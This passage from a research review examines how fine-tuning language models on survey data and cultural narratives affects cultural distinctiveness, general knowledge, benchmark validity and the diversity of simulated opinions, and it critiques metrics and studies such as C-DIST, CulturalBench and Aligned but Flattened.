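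### Does it matter whose answers a model learns?

*From Surveys to Narratives* ran every adapter on every culture's tests, so it also tested adapters trained on one culture's answers with other cultures' tests. CultureLLM's own experiments did not do this.

For the instruction-tuned Llama, a culture's own adapter was best on only two of the ten sets of tests, Chinese and Spanish. The Spanish adapter was best on eight, and it scored more than twice as high as the Arabic adapter on the Arabic tests. Opinions from Mexico and Argentina are very unlikely to be a better guide to what Arabic speakers find offensive than opinions from Jordan and Iraq. The Spanish adapter had probably learned something useful for moderation in general, such as a greater tendency to label text offensive.

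Mixing the cultures did not cause the expected drop in scores either. One adapter trained on all ten cultures' answers averaged 34.6 with this model, well above the separate adapters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an adapter trained on all five cultures beat the culture's own adapter in three of the five. A mixed adapter is trained on more examples, which may help it. But many of those examples give conflicting answers to the same question, which should lower scores if the gains depended on the content of the answers.

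To put a number on how well a set of adapters keeps cultures apart, the researchers propose a cultural distinctiveness score, C-DIST. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be the F1 score of culture *i*'s adapter on culture *j*'s tests. For each culture, they divide the score of its own adapter by the best score that any adapter achieved on its tests, then average the results over all *n* cultures:

C-DIST = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ( *M*ᵢᵢ / maxⱼ *M*ⱼᵢ ).

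They treat 1.0 as the ideal, where every adapter is the best one for its own culture. As an invented example, suppose there are two cultures and the untrained model scores 65 on each culture's test.

| Adapters | A on A's tests | B on A's tests | A on B's tests | B on B's tests | C-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's adapter is best at everything | 40 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0.9 |
| Each is best on its own tests | 50 | 40 | 35 | 45 | 1.0 |
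| The adapters are identical | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the ratio is 40/50, or 0.8, for A's adapter and 60/60, or 1, for B's, so the average is 0.9. In the second row, both ratios are 1, so the adapters get a perfect score even though each does worse than the model did before training. The formula does not include the model's score before training, so C-DIST cannot show whether training helped.

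The third row is more troubling because training has made all the adapters the same. Each one ties for best on its own tests, so C-DIST is again 1.0. The score was meant to detect when training blurs the differences between cultures, but it is perfect when they are blurred completely. A low C-DIST does show that something is wrong, but a high one is hard to interpret without the full table of scores.

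### Adding stories to the survey

With survey data alone, the instruction-tuned Llama's adapters had a C-DIST of 0.76. The researchers suspected that bare survey answers give a model too little context to act on, so they added a Wikipedia article about each culture and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that illustrate them. In a British story, Elena texts her friend Tom to ask whether it is a good time to visit, and on arrival asks if he needs her to leave by a certain time. The question is whether her behaviour is socially acceptable, and the training text includes an explanation. The amount of material ranged from 239 examples for Arabic to 27 for Korean.

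The table shows the effects on the three instruction-tuned models. The last column is the score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry. The researchers used MMLU to check whether cultural training damages general knowledge. They give the score before this training only for Llama.

| Model | Training data | C-DIST | Moderation F1 | MMLU |
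|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | – | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| | survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| | survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| | survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | – | 40.4 | – |
| | survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| | survey and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| | survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | – | 49.1 | – |
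| | survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| | survey and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| | survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

(The researchers give slightly different survey-only scores for Llama and Qwen here than in their main comparison, and do not explain why.)

Adding NormAd's stories raised Llama's moderation score by about 11 points, to well above its score before any training. The stories require the model to judge someone's behaviour, which is much closer to judging a comment than answering a survey question about trust in elections is. The effect on the other two models was small. Gemma returned to roughly its original score. Qwen is a real example of C-DIST's first blind spot, because it reached the highest C-DIST in the study, 0.94, while its moderation score was 1.5 points below the untrained model's.

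The researchers conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct, but their results support this only for NormAd and the survey together. When Wikipedia was added as well, Llama returned to 0.76, and Gemma and Qwen scored lower than with the survey alone.

Around two thirds of Llama's rise in C-DIST to 0.89 came from all the adapters performing more alike, though they also became somewhat better matched to their own cultures. One can compute from the full table of scores that, with survey data, the other cultures' adapters averaged 0.72 on the same scale, 0.04 below a culture's own adapter. With NormAd they averaged about 0.80, and the gap was 0.08. Only the Spanish adapter was then the best on its own culture's tests, compared with two adapters when the survey was used alone.

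### What happens to general knowledge

Survey training lowered Llama's average MMLU score by 2.6 points. Individual scores changed much more, especially in the base model. It scored 35.1 before training, 48.7 after training on Bangladeshi opinions and 19.7 after training on Turkish ones, which is worse than guessing among four options. Training on translated survey data gave similarly erratic results.

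Training on an opinion survey is unlikely to teach a model biology or erase what it knows. The Bengali and Turkish adapters were trained on the same questions with different answers, so the training probably changed how the model responds to multiple-choice questions more than what it knows. When the researchers trained on NormAd alone, Llama's MMLU score fell to 19.6 and Gemma's to 8.1, and 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid. The researchers call these figures "purposely inflated" in the caption without explaining what that means, so the exact percentages are doubtful. But a model that stops naming an option will score badly even if it knows the answers.

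The damage is avoidable. *C-Mining*'s version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.6% on a multilingual version of MMLU, compared with 54.3% before training. Its training pairs included multiple-choice questions, judgements and open answers, and that variety may have kept the model from getting stuck in one format.

### Tests of cultural facts

Several research groups compare training datasets on *CulturalBench*, which tests knowledge, the first of the three aims. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected its 1,696 questions from people who knew the 45 countries and regions covered. The subjects range from food to greetings, and one question is what people in Singapore use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Five people from the region checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer.

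The easy version is ordinary multiple choice. A program can score 40% on it without using the questions, by choosing the option whose embedding is closest to that of the country's name. The hard version therefore presents the four options one at a time, and a model gets credit only if it correctly judges all four as true or false. Random guessing would score 6.25% (0.5⁴), while people scored 92.4%. GPT-5 scored 59.5% in a later test on 14 cultures.

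*C-Mining* and *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) both used the hard version to compare cultural datasets on Qwen2.5 7B. In *CAReDiO*'s own method, language models write and revise examples until they are both typical of a culture and different from others. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training data | *C-Mining*'s comparison | Yao and colleagues' comparison |
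|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| CultureLLM | 39.0 | 34.8 |
| CultureBank | 40.1 | 27.3 |
| CultureSPA | 30.2 | 36.3 |
| The researchers' own | 40.8 | 40.2 |

The two comparisons contradict each other. CultureBank is nearly the best dataset in one and by far the worst in the other. CultureLLM's data raises the score by about four points in one and lowers it by about four in the other. Even the untrained model's scores differ by four points, as much as the effect the researchers are trying to measure. In each comparison, the researchers' own data scored highest. Yao and colleagues averaged over 14 cultures and limited most datasets to 1,000 examples per culture, which may explain part of the disagreement.

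The scoring rule also makes small changes look big. If a model judges each option correctly with probability *p*, and the four judgements are independent, it gets credit for a question with probability *p*⁴. *C-Mining* reports a gain from 34.8% to 40.8%, which would then correspond to a rise in *p* from about 77% to 80%. Answering "true" slightly more often could produce that rise without any new knowledge.

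CultureLLM's results support this worry. Its survey questions contain nothing about Singaporean seats or any other custom. When training on them raises a model's score on CulturalBench, the model must have become better at using what it already knew, or at taking the test. The same data lowered scores by two to four points on the three other cultural benchmarks in *C-Mining*'s comparison.

CulturalBench is also a poor test of how a model handles disagreement. The four-out-of-five rule removes questions on which people from a country are divided, so a model could get full marks and still attribute one opinion to everybody. The benchmark does reveal a related weakness on questions with more than one right answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, where both chopsticks and spoons may be correct. Models averaged 20.9% on these questions, compared with 49.6% on questions with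 one right answer. The gap for people was only 6.1 points.

### How firm are a model's survey answers?

Surveys are the obvious test for the second aim, which is to give a population's opinions. But they favour models trained on survey data, because those models have been trained on the format and sometimes on the same questions. Yao and colleagues found that training Qwen on CultureLLM's data raised its match with real answers to World Values Survey questions from 59.7 to 65.5 out of 100. Telling Qwen to play a person from the culture, without training it on that data, raised the score to 65.0. Training it on CulturePark's data, which also starts from survey answers, lowered the score to 57.8.

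A deeper problem is that a model may not have stable opinions to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the option's number instead of its words. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 across 15 countries. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

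The same instability appeared in a test that didn't ask about values, and it was serious for some subjects but not others. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models being tested rated their preference between applicants. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but made almost no difference for attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

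Khan and colleagues also tested persona prompts. On average, a model's answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as answers from different countries differed from one another. With prompts that a program had optimised on half of the questions, the model's answers still differed from people's almost twice as much as countries' answers differed from one another. Part of the difference between models and people may come from comparing a model's single choices with results that combine many people's answers.

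Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o ranked the countries when all four options favoured one country or the other, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when that was added as a fifth option. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking largely to the forced choice. However, a forced choice could reveal a leaning that the model has learned not to express, and such a leaning might matter in a task with no neutral option. Either way, the result depends on whether the researcher offers a neutral option.

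Later studies have confirmed the problem in more detail. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with World Values Survey respondents, using the average squared difference between their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. American and British respondents differ by 0.009, and German and Iranian respondents by 0.069. When Mistral 7B explained its reasoning before each answer, it differed from Americans by 0.022 if its replies were sampled at random, and by 0.188 if it always chose the most likely next word. Changing only how the words were chosen moved the same model from quite close to Americans to much further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

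Libovický then checked whether opinions go together in a model as they do in people. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He computed the correlation between every pair of questions and measured how far these patterns differed between groups. The distance between any two of the countries was between 0.64 and 0.95. The distance between Mistral and the United States was 1.62 in the set-up where Mistral's average answers best matched Americans'. A model can therefore match a country's average answers without matching how its people's beliefs are connected.

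Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, returned to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They gave them to 12 models with 30 different introductions, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. For each model and question, they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the introductions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so the noise was often larger than the differences between models. This measure is a little harsh. If all the models share a Western default, σ_culture will be small and the ratio high, even when each model answers fairly consistently.

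A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5 3B moved by only 0.11. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed were on the self-expression side. The general Western lean holds when the wording changes, but a claim that a particular model is closer to Finland than to Sweden probably would not.

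Some models also refuse to answer questions that distinguish countries especially well. Llama 3.1 8B declined every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model made for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. Leaving these questions out removes much of the information that a study of culture needs.

All this makes small gains on survey tests, such as CultureSPA's, hard to trust. Using the same wording before and after training removes some of the noise, but it doesn't show that the gain would hold with different wording. Even a gain that held across wordings might not carry over to the third aim, judging cases by local standards. According to *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Shen and colleagues compared three common ways of measuring a model's values and found that the results correlated only weakly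 with how the model acted when those values were at stake.

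## Does the training make models treat a culture's members as alike?

Training often makes models treat a culture's members as alike, and the usual scoring methods favor models that do. Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement and 40% disagree, and researchers score a model by how often its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member. A model that always answers "agree" matches 60% of the time. A model that agrees 60% of the time and disagrees 40% of the time, as the group does, matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

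The same holds for any number of options. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who choose option *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of the model's answers on that option, the expected match is

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ.

This is a weighted average of the shares of people who give each answer, so it can't exceed the largest share, and a model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common answer. Some researchers give partial credit for answers close to the right one. If the credit falls steadily with distance, a model scores best by always giving the median answer, which is just as uniform.

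The effect is large in real data. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had 16 models predict 10,000 answers that World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries had given to six questions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and five that Ziaei had trained on other answers from the survey. Each model received a description of the respondent, about 60 words long, covering age, sex, religion, trust in others and general outlook. The best model matched 57.9% of the answers. A pure national stereotype, which predicts that everyone gives their country's most common answer to each question, would have matched 63.2%. It has a small advantage because the most common answers were calculated from the same data it is tested on.

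A training method can contain the same incentive. Ziaei hoped to preserve the spread of opinion in a country by training a Qwen model with a reward that rose with the number of people there who had given the same answer. This reward is highest when the model always gives the most popular answer. The trained model matched more respondents, but the spread of its answers fell from 73% of the real spread to 21%.

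### Six models before and after training

*Aligned but Flattened* measures how cultural fine-tuning affects accuracy and variety. The researchers trained six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, Tajikistan, China and the United States. They used real answers from 20 respondents per country to 31 questions, each worded in three ways, which gave 24,324 examples. In this data, unlike CultureLLM's, people from the same country can disagree, and the researchers deliberately chose varied answers.

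The models then answered the questions as 80 other respondents from each country. The persona prompt gave the person's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and instructed the model to convince readers that this person had chosen the answer.

The study uses one measure of similarity for everything. For two answers *a* and *b* to a question with *n* ordered options,

*S*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*n* − 1).

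If the options have no order, *S* is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two scores follow from this, both multiplied by 100:

alignment = average of *S*(model's answer as a person, that person's real answer)

diversity = average of 1 − *S*(model's answer as person *i*, model's answer as person *j*), where *i* and *j* come from different countries.

Alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). The table shows how the variety of their answers changed. "Options used" is the average number of different options a model chose for a question across all personas.

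| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after | Most common human answer before | Most common human answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
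| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 40.2% | 54.8% |
| People | 37.9 | | 3.6 | | 50.0% | |

The models' answers varied less than people's even before training, and training removed most of that variety. The researchers also trained a version of each model without the American and Australian answers, to see whether those two countries were responsible for the loss. The results were similar, and Gemma's diversity fell to 0.5, meaning it gave nearly the same answer whichever person it was playing.

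The drop is very large, but the study slightly overstates it in saying that scores this low imply that personas from different countries give identical answers more than 90% of the time. On a question with four ordered options, neighbouring answers differ by only a third of a point, so a diversity of 10 could mean that 30% of pairs differ by one step.

The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the majority view, but the last two columns support this only in part. The models' answers became uniform much more reliably than they came to match the most common human answer. After training, Gemma used 1.1 options per question, so it gave nearly everyone the same answer, but this was the most common human answer only 48% of the time. On the question about attendance at religious services, the Qwen3 model trained without the American and Australian answers mostly chose an option that 6%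 of people had chosen.

### Which kind of sameness?

The diversity score compares personas from different countries, but it also includes disagreements unrelated to nationality, like those between neighbours. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate between-culture erasure. The table illustrates this with the report's opening example, an invented survey about living near one's parents. It gives the diversity score for each case, with answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

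| | Country A | Country B | Average difference between a person from A and one from B | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4 and 8 | 2 and 6 | 3 | 33 |
| Within-culture compression | 5 and 7 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 22 |
| Between-culture erasure | 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Between-culture exaggeration | 5 and 9 | 1 and 5 | 4 | 44 |
| Compression and exaggeration | always 7 | always 3 | 4 | 44 |

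Compression and erasure lower the diversity score by the same amount, so a moderate drop could come from either. The caricature in the last row scores higher than the real people, so a model could keep a high score while stereotyping every country.

Scores near zero are easier to interpret. If almost every Nigerian persona gives the same answer as almost every Chinese and Bolivian persona, the Nigerian personas can't differ much from each other. The trained models therefore show both erasure and compression, but not the caricature, because the personas mostly gave one answer that wasn't specific to any country.

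### How much of the drop comes from the settings?

The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model always gave its most probable answer. A model might have learned perfectly that 60% of people agree in one country and 90% in another. At temperature 0, it would still answer "agree" for everyone in both countries, so its diversity would be zero even though it had learned about the disagreement within each country and the difference between them.

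Temperature can't explain the whole drop in variety, because the researchers used the same temperature before training, when answers varied much more between personas. Some of that earlier variety may have been inaccurate, though. The prompt instructed the models to be convincing as a particular person, which can lead to exaggeration, and their alignment was lower before training. The researchers would have had to record the probability of every option to find out what the models had learned.

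Answers to one question in the study suggest another problem. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "trust somewhat", 26.9% "do not trust very much", 15.4% "do not trust at all", and the remaining 3.8% said they trust them completely. Nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers suggest that this was a cautious choice, because the option falls between "trust somewhat" and "do not trust at all", and the three together cover almost everyone.

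By the study's own score, however, it was the wrong choice. A model that always answers "trust somewhat" would have an average similarity of

1 − (0.038 × 1/3 + 0.269 × 1/3 + 0.154 × 2/3) = 0.79,

while one that always answers "do not trust very much" would have

1 − (0.038 × 2/3 + 0.538 × 1/3 + 0.154 × 1/3) = 0.74.

"Trust somewhat" is both the most common answer and the median, so a model trained to give either would have chosen it. The training data may explain why this model did not. Because the researchers selected for variety, the four answers to four-option questions were almost equally common in the data (22%, 29%, 28% and 21%), and "trust somewhat" may have been rarer there than it is among people. The percentages for this question also match 14, 7, 4 and 1 people out of 26, so the human comparison may rest on very few respondents.

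### The Nigerians the models matched worst

*Aligned but Flattened* tracked the Nigerian group that the models matched least well. Qwen2.5's alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6, even though the model's overall alignment rose.

The researchers describe this as a decline in every model family, but their detailed results are mixed. After training on all 14 countries, alignment with the group fell in three models, one of them by only 0.2 points, and rose in the other three. It fell in all six when the researchers left out the American and Australian answers, which is surprising because removing Western answers might be expected to help Nigerians. One small group in one country is weak evidence, but it is a reason to report results for the worst-served groups separately.

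The researchers also offer an explanation for the loss of variety. For each question, they recorded the 100 most active units in every layer of the network, then pooled them across questions. In most cases, the trained model reused less than 10% of the units that had been active before training, and the newly active units numbered less than half the original set. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning compresses cultural information into a narrow part of the network, which has no room for minority views. They call this an interpretive lens and do not claim to have shown a cause. The loss of variety could also explain the drop in active units, since a model that gives only one answer per question may need fewer units to produce it.

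### Disagreement within a country

Ziaei measured within-culture compression directly, by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers for each country and question. The ratio is 1 when the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and 0 when the model's answers are all the same. Ziaei trained the models on 100,000 answers to 15 questions and tested them on the other six, so they could not just memorise each question's most common answer. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce each person's answer, with DPO, in which it learns to prefer that answer to one from a different sort of person.

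| Model and training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4% | 52.9% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, DPO | 38.4% | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 49.7% | 57.9% | 0.64 | 0.50 |

All three models became more accurate, and their answers became less varied. With Qwen, DPO reduced this variety about twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning did for the same accuracy.

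But Tulu, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, lost much more of the variation in its answers before Ziaei's survey training than during it. Llama 3.1 had a spread of 1.22 before any instruction tuning, so its answers varied more than people's. Ordinary training to follow instructions, the first stage of turning it into Tulu, reduced the spread to 0.59.

The spread also shrank more for other countries than for rich Western ones. Before instruction tuning, it was about the same for five rich Western countries (1.21) and seven others, such as Brazil, China and Kenya (1.22). Instruction tuning reduced it to 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the rest, and survey training reduced it further, to 0.76 and 0.33. The final figure was 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. This difference would not have been visible from accuracy, because the model matched 61% of Nigerian answers and 54% of British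 ones. The Qwen models had almost no such gap, so the method does not always produce one.

A model that gives one best guess per person inevitably loses some of the spread in people's real answers. Two Ethiopian men of the same age, faith and outlook may disagree, but the model receives the same description of both and gives the same answer. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would keep about 0.31 of the real spread on average. The model's answers kept well over that share for the Western countries but less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so the model treated people in those three countries as more alike than the descriptions justified.

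Ziaei also checked whether temperature was responsible for the compression. Sampling Tulu's answers at a temperature of 1.0, which follows the model's own probabilities, changed only 3.7% of them and raised the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. After training, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer to each question, so temperature 0 had hidden little variation. This is stronger evidence of compression than the results at temperature 0, but Ziaei ran the check only on models trained with DPO.

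A model can give the same answer for everyone without that answer being unflattering. One survey question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). After survey training, Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. Real answers in Kenya averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95, so Kenyans disagree strongly. GPT-4o also answered 1 for everyone without any survey training, which suggests that both models learned the respectable answer from their general training. Most people would prefer a chatbot to give users this answer, but it badly misrepresents Kenyan opinion and would mislead someone planning a campaign against domestic violence.

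### When training restores the disagreement

The opposite result is also possible. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small Gemma and Qwen models on individual answers to the World Values Survey and two American surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question coincide. For shares *p*ₖ, this probability is

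*C* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ².

*C* is 0.52 for the group in which 60% agree, the same figure as before, because a model that copies the group's proportions matches a random member as often as two members match each other. The researchers divided the model's *C* by the real people's, separately for each question and each demographic group with at least 60 respondents. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers match one another as often as the group members' answers do, and a ratio of 2 means they match twice as often.

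Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all three did worst on the World Values Survey. After more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. For the model that started closest to the right variety, it rose to 2.22 on one of the American surveys before falling back toward 1.

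Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's *C* differs from the people's by at most √*D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real response distribution and the model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on individual answers reduces *D*, so with enough data the model's answers must also become about as varied as the people's. This agrees with the earlier calculation that training on individual answers preserves their proportions. It also counts against the idea that models lack the capacity to represent minority views, since the models in this study had only 2 to 4 billion parameters.

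The most likely reason the models in *Aligned but Flattened* collapsed, even after training on eight times as many examples, is how the researchers read the answers. Skobelev and colleagues used the model's probability for every option, while *Aligned but Flattened* recorded only the most probable one. The same trained model could therefore look well calibrated in one study and completely uniform in the other. Ziaei's results fit this explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning reduced the spread of answers only a little, and DPO, which does not aim to match the real proportions, reduced it more.

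The good result has limits. *C* measures only how much people disagree, so a model that swaps the 60% and the 40% still gets a perfect ratio. The ratios are medians, and individual groups can be far from them. The benefit is clearest when researchers simulate a whole population. Someone who asks a chatbot what Koreans think about marriage gets one reply, and sees the disagreement in the model's probabilities only if the reply describes it.

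### Errors that move from one group to another

If a model is worst at representing a few groups, an obvious remedy is to train it on those groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with Bielik, a Polish model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. They created 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States by combining country, sex, age and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which is missing from the seventh wave of the survey. Each model answered one question, "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. It answered 100 times per persona, at a temperature of 0.7.

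They scored the answers with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the model's answers along the scale to turn them into the real ones. With *F*(*k*) as the share of people who answered *k* or lower, and *G*(*k*) as the same share for the model, the distance is

*W* = ( |*F*(1) − *G*(1)| + |*F*(2) − *G*(2)| + … + |*F*(9) − *G*(9)| ) / 9.

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10. Bielik was worst at playing Americans. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a mid-level education, 37% answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time, which gave a distance of 0.365.

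The researchers trained an adapter on Bielik's five worst personas, all American, using each group's most common answer to each of 236 questions unrelated to religion. The average distance for these personas fell by 16.8%, and all five improved. The effect on the other 58 varied by country.

| Personas not used in training | Average change in distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
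| American | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Chinese | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

After training, the five worst personas were all Chinese, four of them over 65 and the fifth between 50 and 64. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance more than tripled, to 0.439, worse than for any persona before training. Across all 63 personas, the average distance rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245. The average change for the 58 untrained personas was too small for a standard statistical test to detect, because improvements for Slovak personas offset the worse results for Chinese ones.

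Qwen did even worse. Its five worst personas were Chinese, and training on Chinese answers increased their average distance by 13.9%. The average distance rose by 27.6% for the other Chinese personas and fell by 13.5% for the American ones.

Czolgowski and Iyasele think that an adapter learns to shift answers in the same direction for everybody, which improves results for groups similar to the target and worsens them for distant ones. Bielik's results fit this well. Its answers moved up the scale, which suited religious Americans and Slovaks but not the Chinese, 52% of whom answered 1. Qwen's results fit less well, because a shift towards Chinese values should have lowered its answers, but they rose even further for the Chinese persona that the researchers plot.

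Both adapters may therefore have taught the models to give higher numbers, whichever country the training answers came from. Training Bielik on the Chinese personas would test this. If it gave higher numbers again, the training would have changed how it answers in general more than how it portrays Americans. CultureLLM's data seems to have had a similar effect, teaching models to commit to an option.

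The experiment covers one question and three countries, so it can't show how often errors move this way. But under either explanation, what the model learned about one group affected its answers about the others. This makes the usual practice of reporting one average across cultures look risky.

### Studies that found fewer failures

Two studies of written answers report that models do better after cultural training. They count different failures, and only one of them counts stereotyping.

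Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, asked models hostile questions about 11 cultures, such as how Arab xenophobia keeps Arabs from accepting new ideas. They then trained three models on pairs of answers, one better than the other, to other questions of this kind. In many pairs, a Llama model had written a safe answer and Mistral had written a harmful one on request. The data also included about 6,700 harmless questions and answers from CultureBank.

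The share of harmful answers from Mistral 7B fell from 71.96% to 2.35% on questions tailored to each culture, and from 17.69% to 3.07% on general questions with a culture's name added. The study's headline result, a fall from 71.96% to 3.07%, combines figures from these two different sets of questions. The improvements also depended on the training method. On the general questions, harmful answers from Microsoft's Phi fell from 9.3% to 3.1% with a method called ORPO, but rose to 32.6% with DPO on the same data.

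Banerjee and colleagues include stereotyping in their definition of cultural harm and list it first among typical errors, but they did not count it separately. GPT-4 and a safety model classified each answer only as harmful or not, and human experts settled disagreements between the two. Many of the questions contain a stereotype, so a model that stops agreeing with them repeats fewer hostile stereotypes. It could do this by declining to answer, and it could still describe all Arabs as devoted to their parents, because that would not be marked as harmful. The training pairs also differ from most culture-specific instruction data because they teach a model to respond safely to insults about a culture. CultureLLM's pairs, for example, teach it to give the culture's opinions.

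Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, did count stereotyping. They collected 1,500 prompts on subjects such as festivals, crafts and food, and compared seven models, including versions of CultureLLM and CulturePark. The failures they counted were stereotyping (overgeneralised claims about a culture), homogenisation (treating an internally diverse culture as uniform), vague or evasive answers, and norms applied in the wrong setting. The table gives the percentage of prompts with each failure for five of the models. H³Fusion is the best of three general-purpose models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

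| Model | Stereotyping | Homogenisation | Any of the four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6 | 23.5 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 18.8 | 22.9 | 52.7 |
| H³Fusion | 18.9 | 22.1 | 49.6 |
| CultureLLM | 13.7 | 18.4 | 41.2 |
| CulturePark | 10.9 | 15.8 | 36.4 |

CulturePark stereotyped a culture about half as often as Qwen did, even though it uses simulated speakers. This result is the best evidence against the worry that cultural training produces stereotypes, although one would expect models trained to give definite opinions to overgeneralise more.

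However, the study compares different models, not the same model before and after training, so CulturePark's lower figure could come from its base model or its writing style. Kashyap and colleagues also don't say whether people or another language model labelled the failures, and a model might share the stereotypes.

The test also measures something different from the survey studies. One prompt asks whether alcohol should be served at all family gatherings, and the preferred answer is that customs vary between cultures and families. A model can give everybody this answer without stereotyping anyone, but it might still choose "do not trust very much" for every Nigerian in a survey, because a survey question doesn't let it say that people differ. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the models do not yet fully capture diversity within cultures, and even CulturePark treated a diverse culture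 as uniform in about one answer in six.

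## Should a model speak for a culture?

A model without cultural training still has a default outlook. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) argues that if nobody can steer a model away from its outlook, it is of little use to people who don't share it. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) warns that because governments have begun to use models in making policy, one set of moral beliefs could become hard to dislodge in the longer term.

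Group averages are also useful in themselves. A nurse moving to Amman may want to know what people there think of mothers who work outside the home. If a chatbot replies only that opinions differ, she learns nothing specific to Amman. In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, a philosopher's account of what is wrong with stereotypes, Blum (2004) warns critics of stereotypes not to deny sound statistics about groups. Without figures on income, health or schooling, for example, nobody could tell which groups a society treats unfairly.

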